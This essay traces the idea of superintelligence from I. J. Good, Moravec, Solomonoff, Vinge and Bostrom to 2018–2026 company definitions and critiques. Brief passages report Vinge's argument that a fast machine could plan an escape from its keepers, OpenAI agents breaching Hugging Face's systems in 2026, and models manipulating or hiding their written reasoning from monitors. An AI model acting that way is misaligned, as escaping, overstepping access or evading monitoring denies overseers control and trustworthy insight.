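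But fast hardware is not enough. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had originally guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns to supply the missing programs. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) dates the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to a contest in 2012. The winning network was trained by backpropagation, a method Bostrom had thought unsuitable for large networks, and was not a product of neuroscience.

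Moravec thought that even machines no cleverer than people would threaten human existence, because they would have enormous advantages in competition. He still wanted to build them soon. Sooner or later, he wrote, a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive, and a larger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving it. This resembles the opening sentence of I. J. Good's 1965 paper, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. However, Good meant the survival of people, while the culture Moravec wanted to preserve might consist mainly of machines. Moravec's warning also does not depend on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and he may have reached it independently.

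### Solomonoff's community of machines

Ray Solomonoff, one of the three people who stayed for the whole Dartmouth meeting, argued that progress would accelerate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out milestones leading to a machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists together. He reported that attempts at self-improvement had so far failed. Newell and Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might take from one to 50 years to develop. Meanwhile, bright students were going into the expert-system business instead of theory.

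His argument begins with a machine about as good as a human scientist, whereas Good's begins with one that surpasses everybody. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying what it had learned would be cheap. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, research would go twice as fast, and the price of computing would halve every two years instead of every four. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists. Solomonoff put this into two equations:

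dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

- c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, as a multiple of the human community.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start.
- R is the fraction of a human community that a year's spending would buy at the starting price.
- A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. After ten halvings in forty years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a community in the first year, so R is 0.1. The equations give these sizes:

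| Years after the start | Size of the community | Size if extra researchers did not speed up progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| 10.9 | more than 100 | 4.2 |

For the first four years the feedback makes almost no difference. After about 11 years the community becomes infinite, which Solomonoff took to mean that the equations would no longer hold by then. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. People would then face something like relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in one year.

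The equations assume that research never gets harder, which Thorstad's evidence on computer chips contradicts. But research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the last. If research gets harder at that rate, the equations still reach infinity, but later. They fail to reach it only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the one before. A more serious problem is that the equations leave out factories and experiments, which extra researchers may not speed up as much.

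Solomonoff does not mention Good in his paper and seems to have worked out his version of the intelligence explosion independently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list both men among earlier writers on the subject.

### Vinge and the limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, openly built on Good's work. At a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the prediction largely on the trend in hardware, for which he cited Moravec. He also saw three routes besides AI. Computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. He thought this last route, which grew out of Engelbart's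 plan, was probably easier than pure AI.

Vinge called the event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recorded, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can imagine the results of an action before trying it. Minds that did this much faster would change the world in ways people could foresee no better than animals could have foreseen human history. He wrote that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, when they tried to extrapolate technology and met "an opaque wall across the future".

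This exaggerates how little people could predict. Someone who plays checkers against Chinook cannot foresee its moves, but she can be sure that she won't win. Vinge himself predicted that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman machines and that people could not keep them confined. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have the equivalent of ten years to plan an escape in about five minutes of their time.

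Vinge took his account of runaway machine intelligence from Good, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the paragraph he quoted, but Good had discussed human extinction in other writings. Vinge knew at least some of these, since he also cited Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

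Vinge also wrote that Eric Drexler's proposal to confine ultraintelligent machines was Good's machine "with a dose of caution". The remark is odd because the passage from Good that Vinge had just quoted already makes the machine's benefits depend on control. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a revised version of the essay, keeps the quotation from Good but drops the remark.

### How people quote Good

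Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted the whole sentence, and so did Bostrom (2014) in *Superintelligence*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thinking about AI risk, also includes the condition and describes it as a hint of danger.

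Others leave out the proviso. organism.earth, in a collection of quotations from Good, ends the sentence at "ever make" with a full stop, so readers cannot tell that anything is missing. A course page at Roanoke College takes the shortened sentence from Barrat, who cut it deliberately and restored the ending a few paragraphs later to show what people leave out. The page does include Barrat's warning that control "isn't a given". In a Financial Times article, a speaker who appears to be Bostrom calls AI "the last invention humans will ever need to make", without any proviso.

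Barrat says that people almost always drop both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence about survival, but he gives no count. Vinge and Bostrom, two of the most influential writers on the subject, both kept the proviso, though neither quoted the opening sentence with it. Julius Lukasiewicz echoed that sentence in 1974, changing it to say that survival "may depend" on the machine. He added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant.

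Cutting the proviso turns a conditional statement into a promise. Good is partly to blame, because elsewhere in the paper he repeated without it that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make". Cutting the opening sentence hides the fact that he wanted people to build the machine soon. Quoted with only the proviso, he seems mainly to be giving a warning, and quoted with neither, he sounds like a confident forecaster. In the full text he recommended building a machine he did not yet know how to control, because he thought people would not survive without it. By 1998 he had lost confidence in that recommendation, but people were still quoting the 1965 paper.

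### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligence"

By 1993 Vinge was using "ultraintelligent" only when he discussed Good. His own terms were "superhuman intelligence", "superhumanity" and sometimes "superintelligence". Much of the discussion at that time took place on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. According to lukeprog, Bostrom and the AI writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed ideas from the list in their published work. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, and the archive a commenter found online starts only in 1996. This makes it hard to tell who on the list first preferred "superintelligence", or why.

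The change is easier to follow in drafts of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence but also wrote of educating "the artilect", a rival word that combines "artificial" and "intellect". He changed this to "the machines" in the revised version.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Good had required a machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, which guaranteed that it would be better at designing machines. Bostrom's wording allows exceptions, though designing machines would probably fall under scientific creativity. His definition also covers intellects that are not machines, such as one made of cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single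 intellects, and he pointed out that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 1998 paper gives Good's argument, starting from human-level AI, but does not mention him in the text. Bostrom added that faster processors, even without better programs, would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind of ordinary ability that thinks very quickly. Vinge had doubted that speed alone would achieve much, asking whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight.

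In his 2014 book Bostrom quoted Good at length and dropped the word "singularity", which he thought had acquired too many meanings and an air of techno-utopianism. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces the book to ideas Bostrom encountered two decades earlier, when he joined the transhumanists. By 2014 the singularity was well known to the public, and Donoho attributes this to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to Yudkowsky. Donoho thinks the singularity is the wrong explanation for recent progress, and complains that its critics never spread their objections as widely as the idea itself.

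Bostrom compared AI to a train that would probably rush straight through "Humanville Station". He expected a faster transition from human-level machines to superintelligence than did the experts in the surveys he cited, which put him closer to Good. The experts' median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2040. They saw only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, but a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty.

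Some people in AI rejected the whole approach. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, called the book closer to science fiction than to a technical or philosophical study, and advised readers of alarming articles to ask whether the author had any hands-on experience. That is sensible advice about forecasts of particular technologies, but it doesn't answer the argument for an explosion, which was also made by Good and Solomonoff, both of whom had worked on intelligent machines. A review essay republished by TRANSCEND makes a better objection, which is that intelligence gets harder to increase the more of it one has. According to the essay, researchers learned this by trying to build self-improving machines. The failures with the General Problem Solver and Eurisko support this, but only for programs that never came close to general human ability.

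### Did the pioneers ignore the danger?

Bostrom claimed that the pioneers of AI "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI", even though they thought human-level AI was near. He added that they mostly did not consider that their work might involve risk, and gave "no lip service" to safety concerns.

Early AI researchers had evidently thought of greater-than-human AI, though few wrote about it at length. Alan Turing discussed the possibility twice on the radio in 1951. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, and in 1963 Claude Shannon described the question of what to do if machines took over as "often discussed".

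The claim about risk also has clear exceptions. Turing called the prospect a danger and considered turning off the power. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned the readers of *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to correct, and Arthur Samuel replied. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be the extermination of the human race and that machines should aim to serve people.

These exceptions do not refute a claim about most pioneers. Turing died before the Dartmouth meeting, and Wiener and Good were not in the group that wrote the best-known early programs. That group published very little about the danger, and Samuel's reply dismissed it. Even so, many of the researchers who answered the 1972 survey called the risk of an eventual takeover "substantial". Bostrom is right that the early researchers did almost no work on safety, but "no lip service" goes too far. Publishing little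 about the problem does not show that they had failed to imagine it.

### The founders' complaint and the name "AGI"

While outsiders discussed superintelligence, some of the field's older members complained that it had given up even on matching human intelligence. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, who thought that concern for "respectability" had had a stultifying effect on AI researchers. In Nilsson's view, they now concentrated on what he called weak AI, which provides "aids to human thought", and neglected strong AI, the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence. Bostrom reports similar complaints from Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston.

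Nilsson's weak AI is close to what J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had wanted to build. They thought such aids could take human thought further than it had ever gone, but Nilsson saw them as a sign of timidity. In his complaint, he asked colleagues to return to human-level AI and did not mention going beyond it.

Researchers who shared this goal needed a name for it, since "artificial intelligence" had come to include route planners and spam filters. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on the military uses of new technology, but few people noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to Goertzel, his former colleague, as the title for a book of papers on machines with broad abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. Bostrom noted the following year that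 interest in the subject had grown somewhat, though he knew of no major breakthrough. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind.

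## The aim as declared company policy

DeepMind, which Shane Legg founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said its mission was to "solve intelligence". Like the name "artificial intelligence", this phrase doesn't specify how intelligent a machine should be. It was still an unusual goal for a business when most AI products did a single job. By 2025 several companies had announced that they wanted to build machines that exceed people, though they usually meant less by this than I. J. Good had in 1965.

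### OpenAI's charter

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it wrote of "human-level AI", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. That phrase suggests machines that match people. OpenAI set a higher goal in its charter of April 2018, where it said it would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

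A machine that met this definition would exceed people, but perhaps not by much. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A machine that did slightly better than ordinary workers in just over half of all paid work could count as AGI and still be no match for a good mathematician. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) said OpenAI wanted machines "smarter than people", which the charter does not require. However, OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* similarly describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans".

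The charter's aim may be broader than Good's in one respect. Good included only intellectual activities, while much paid work is physical, such as lifting patients or mending pipes.

Economic value is also an awkward standard because machines change which work is valuable. People once earned wages by doing sums, but computers made that work almost free, and it now has little economic value. If the same happens to bookkeeping and translation, the work that remains valuable will be whatever machines still do badly. Applying OpenAI's definition would require fixing a list of jobs and prices in advance, and the charter contains no such list.

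BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed on another definition of AGI, as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology at that point. The test is useful in a contract because profits can be measured, but it does not measure intelligence. An unintelligent program could pass if everybody needed it, and a machine far more intelligent than any person would fail if its owner gave it away.

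### Beyond AGI

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defined superintelligence in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

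The comparison with a corporation is a large departure from earlier definitions. Nick Bostrom's explicitly excluded companies. A hundred thousand copies of an ordinary programmer might match a large company's output without any of them being cleverer than the people they replaced.

Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not explain what that sense was. A month earlier, in remarks that Time quotes, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected but "matter much less", and that "a long continuation" would follow before superintelligence. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine to cost only twice as much as one of ordinary ability. Altman either doubted that the two were so close or was using "AGI" for something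 weaker than Good's machine of ordinary ability.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that OpenAI was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". He also predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He used "singularity" for rapid progress that people get used to, in which "wonders become routine", whereas Vernor Vinge had used it for a point beyond which nobody could predict much.

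His confidence grew quickly. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), written that December, he called "almost certain" within another ten years what had been conceivable in 2023. He added that AI could already beat most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. These are real achievements, but competitions have set problems and clear marking. Samuel's checkers program also benefited from a task with an exact test of success.

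By April 2026 OpenAI had a new definition, which The Decoder quotes as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". In Fortune, Goldman (2026) gave only the part about outperforming the smartest humans, but the condition about AI assistance makes a large difference. Suppose a brilliant chemist may consult the machine being tested. She can always submit its answer as her own, so it can beat her only if she overrules it and is wrong. If it regularly beat her, she would have become a hindrance to it, which is how J. C. R. Licklider expected his human-computer partnership to end. If she may consult only weaker machines, the standard depends on which ones, and it rises whenever someone releases a better assistant.

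### Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Microsoft

Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 started a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Fortune, 2024). In the company's founding statement, they promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They did not define superintelligence. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but gave no way to measure whether safety was ahead.

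Sutskever and his partners disagreed with OpenAI about how to reach this aim. Altman argues in *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that developers and society can learn from each version. Sutskever's group planned to sell nothing in the meantime, so that customers and product deadlines could not rush it. But this also deprives the group of evidence about how its systems fail when millions of people use them.

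Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he wanted everyone to have their own. He said it would help people reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends, probably through glasses that see what the wearer sees. He said unnamed rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

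None of these uses requires a machine to be more intelligent than a person. A program of modest intelligence that knew its user well could remind her of a friend's birthday. Zuckerberg mostly described amplifying human intellect, the aim that Licklider and Engelbart pursued, but he called it superintelligence, a word that came into use for machines that surpass people. He also expected superintelligence to discover things that "aren't imaginable today", but he did not explain how a machine able to do that would remain an accessory.

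Microsoft took up this aim late. According to Fortune (2025), its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. On 6 November 2025 it announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman, formerly of DeepMind. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined the terms more clearly than the other executives did. He wrote that AGI is often seen as AI that can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence can go far beyond it.

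He then explained that Microsoft was instead building a "humanist superintelligence" that would work within limits, mostly in particular fields. His main example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had scored 85 per cent on the difficult diagnostic cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, against about 20 per cent for the best doctors. Erler and Müller point out that Bostrom called this "domain-specific" superintelligence, and that the chess computer Deep Blue is an example. Chinook would be another. James Lighthill, who saw no scientific reason to build a machine that could do everything, would have had few objections to Microsoft's plan.

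Comparisons between doctors and machines also need careful reading. Roitblat describes another study of diagnosis, in which researchers spent a long time refining a language model's instructions, then compared the model with doctors who had written their own instructions in a few minutes. He argues that the win came from the intelligence of whoever wrote the better instructions.

Suleyman's limits are meant as a safety measure. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee the safety of a machine that is cleverer than people and still improving. A machine that only diagnoses diseases should be easier to contain. But the first product on his list is a companion that would help everyone learn, act and feel supported. Microsoft says it will give up some capability to keep people in control, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises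 to keep humans in charge*. That promise will be harder to keep with a companion that has to be useful for almost everything than with a diagnostic program.

### The definitions beside Good's

| Source | Whom or what the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| OpenAI, 2018, on AGI | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Any margin |
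| OpenAI, 2023 | AGI | Not stated | "Dramatically" |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Suleyman, 2025, on superintelligence in general | Human performance | All tasks | Far |
| Suleyman, 2025, on Microsoft's own aim | Not stated | Mostly particular fields | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Not stated | Any margin |

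Suleyman's general definition is the closest to Good's, but it describes a machine he says Microsoft is not building. Safe Superintelligence and Meta have not said what would count as failure, so they could claim success at any time.

Good's own definition is also hard to test. One person who outperforms a machine at one intellectual activity is enough to show that the machine falls short, but nobody could check every activity to prove that a machine had met the definition. Roitblat adds that any claim about general ability is hard to test because a correct answer does not reveal whether the machine used a method that works elsewhere. For example, a program might be asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are removed. One program might try every arrangement. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour,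 while the missing corners were the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both answer no, but only the second method gives an immediate answer for a much larger board. A varied set of new problems would make tricks that fit a single test less useful, but could never rule them out.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a machine that exceeds enough human abilities can be very useful or very dangerous, even if it doesn't exceed all of them as the full definition requires. He adds that present methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, a weakness Ashby's amplifier shared. If Pachocki is right, machines might pass the tests long before they were good at judging a constitution, and could still change the world in the meantime.

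### What the companies say about the past

The executives who mention the founders of AI mostly refer to Alan Turing. Suleyman wrote that AI had effectively passed the Turing test "without any fanfare". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains a similar remark about "the popular conception of the Turing test". Neither cites an experiment. Still, a modern chatbot may well meet Turing's undemanding 1950 forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted.

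Suleyman presents the Turing test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, which is not quite accurate. The test measures how well a machine imitates a human, so passing it is no evidence that the machine has begun to exceed human intellect.

Neither OpenAI's charter nor the essays by Altman, Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Pachocki mention Good or the Dartmouth proposal. Pachocki credits Ray Kurzweil, writing at the end of the twentieth century, with predicting the moment when machines start to exceed human intelligence. More than thirty years earlier, Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Suleyman writes that superintelligence "could be the best invention ever", but only if it puts human interests above everything else. This resembles Good's most famous sentence, which also includes a proviso, though there is no sign that Suleyman had Good in mind.

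### The case against building it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Their reasons ranged from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction. They meant machines that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is closer to Good's definition than any aim the companies have adopted. The ban might therefore not apply to Microsoft's medical programs, and perhaps not to Meta's glasses.

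OpenAI had given two reasons for going ahead in 2023. It said that superintelligence would make the world much better, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building it falls every year, more groups are trying, and enforcement would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. But in the same document OpenAI proposes that governments or companies limit how fast AI capability may grow each year, and says that tracking computing power and energy could help an international inspectorate. An authority that could hold growth to a low rate could presumably also stop it for a while. OpenAI's argument is stronger if a ban must last for decades, since cheap computers would eventually let small groups break it unnoticed.

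Another criticism is that the aim is too vague to guide anyone. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AGI should not be the "north-star goal" of AI research. They said the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that researchers should choose more specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. OpenAI's record supports the first point, since the company has described AGI by the work machines do, by how smart they are and, with Microsoft, by profit. Suleyman partly agrees. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and says that Microsoft is not building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence".

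Roitblat objects that the companies are further from the goal than they think. People choose the problems, collect the training data and design the network, and the machine adjusts numbers. He wrote in 2025 that such a system could repeat the solution to the checkerboard puzzle because people had published it, but could not have the insight needed to solve a puzzle nobody had solved. This part of his case has aged fastest. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026, and by September Pachocki wrote that its models were starting to push the boundaries of science. This is a company's account of its own products but, if accurate, it contradicts Roitblat's claim that such systems could not make discoveries at all.

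Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly, however capable the tools are. OpenAI responded to this view without naming anyone. It accepted the description for AI at about the level of 2025, which it said needed little additional regulation, but reserved the word "superintelligence" for systems that might develop and spread faster than any society had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor also meant their description as a forecast, which casts doubt on OpenAI's aim, but OpenAI adopted only the part that favours light regulation.

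### Asking governments to prepare

By 2026 OpenAI was asking governments to plan for superintelligence. It wrote in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page accompanying its April policy paper, that small policy changes would not be enough "as we move toward superintelligence". OpenAI also claimed that the transition was already under way. According to The Decoder, the proposals include a public wealth fund, a four-day working week and higher taxes on capital gains for top earners. Goldman reports that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

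The proposals concern how to share the gains from superintelligence and soften its effects, so they assume that somebody will build it. Three years earlier, OpenAI had written that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults" for AI systems. The signatories of the 2025 Statement demanded that people also decide whether to have superintelligence, which OpenAI had not suggested.

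### Slowing down

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki wrote that the agents had followed a rule against tricking people but had violated the spirit of their training in other ways. That same month, according to Fortune (2026), Altman still expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world".

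Pachocki was more worried. OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. If trainers reward only the result and never grade the reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He reported that this method was becoming less dependable because models increasingly mixed their reasoning with messages that trainers have to grade, were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and could do more without writing out their reasoning. He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards.

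He did not propose giving up the aim. He expected AI to take over more and more of its own development, and said OpenAI was directing its research toward this because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and that its agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

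Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI. This reason is serious, since a weak system may be unable to stop a strong one. But it applies equally to every laboratory, and each new defensive system gives the others something to defend against. Pachocki recognized part of this danger when he warned that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

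In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had made a more specific promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under this promise, OpenAI would still have helped to build AGI. Altman does not repeat the promise in *Our principles* (2026). He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", and warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as less about AGI and more about power.

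A slowdown of this kind differs from the prohibition mainly in how it handles uncertainty. The prohibition bars everyone from building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it, whereas Pachocki's plan lets development continue as far as confidence in its safety allows. Until there are common standards, each laboratory decides for itself whether it is confident enough.
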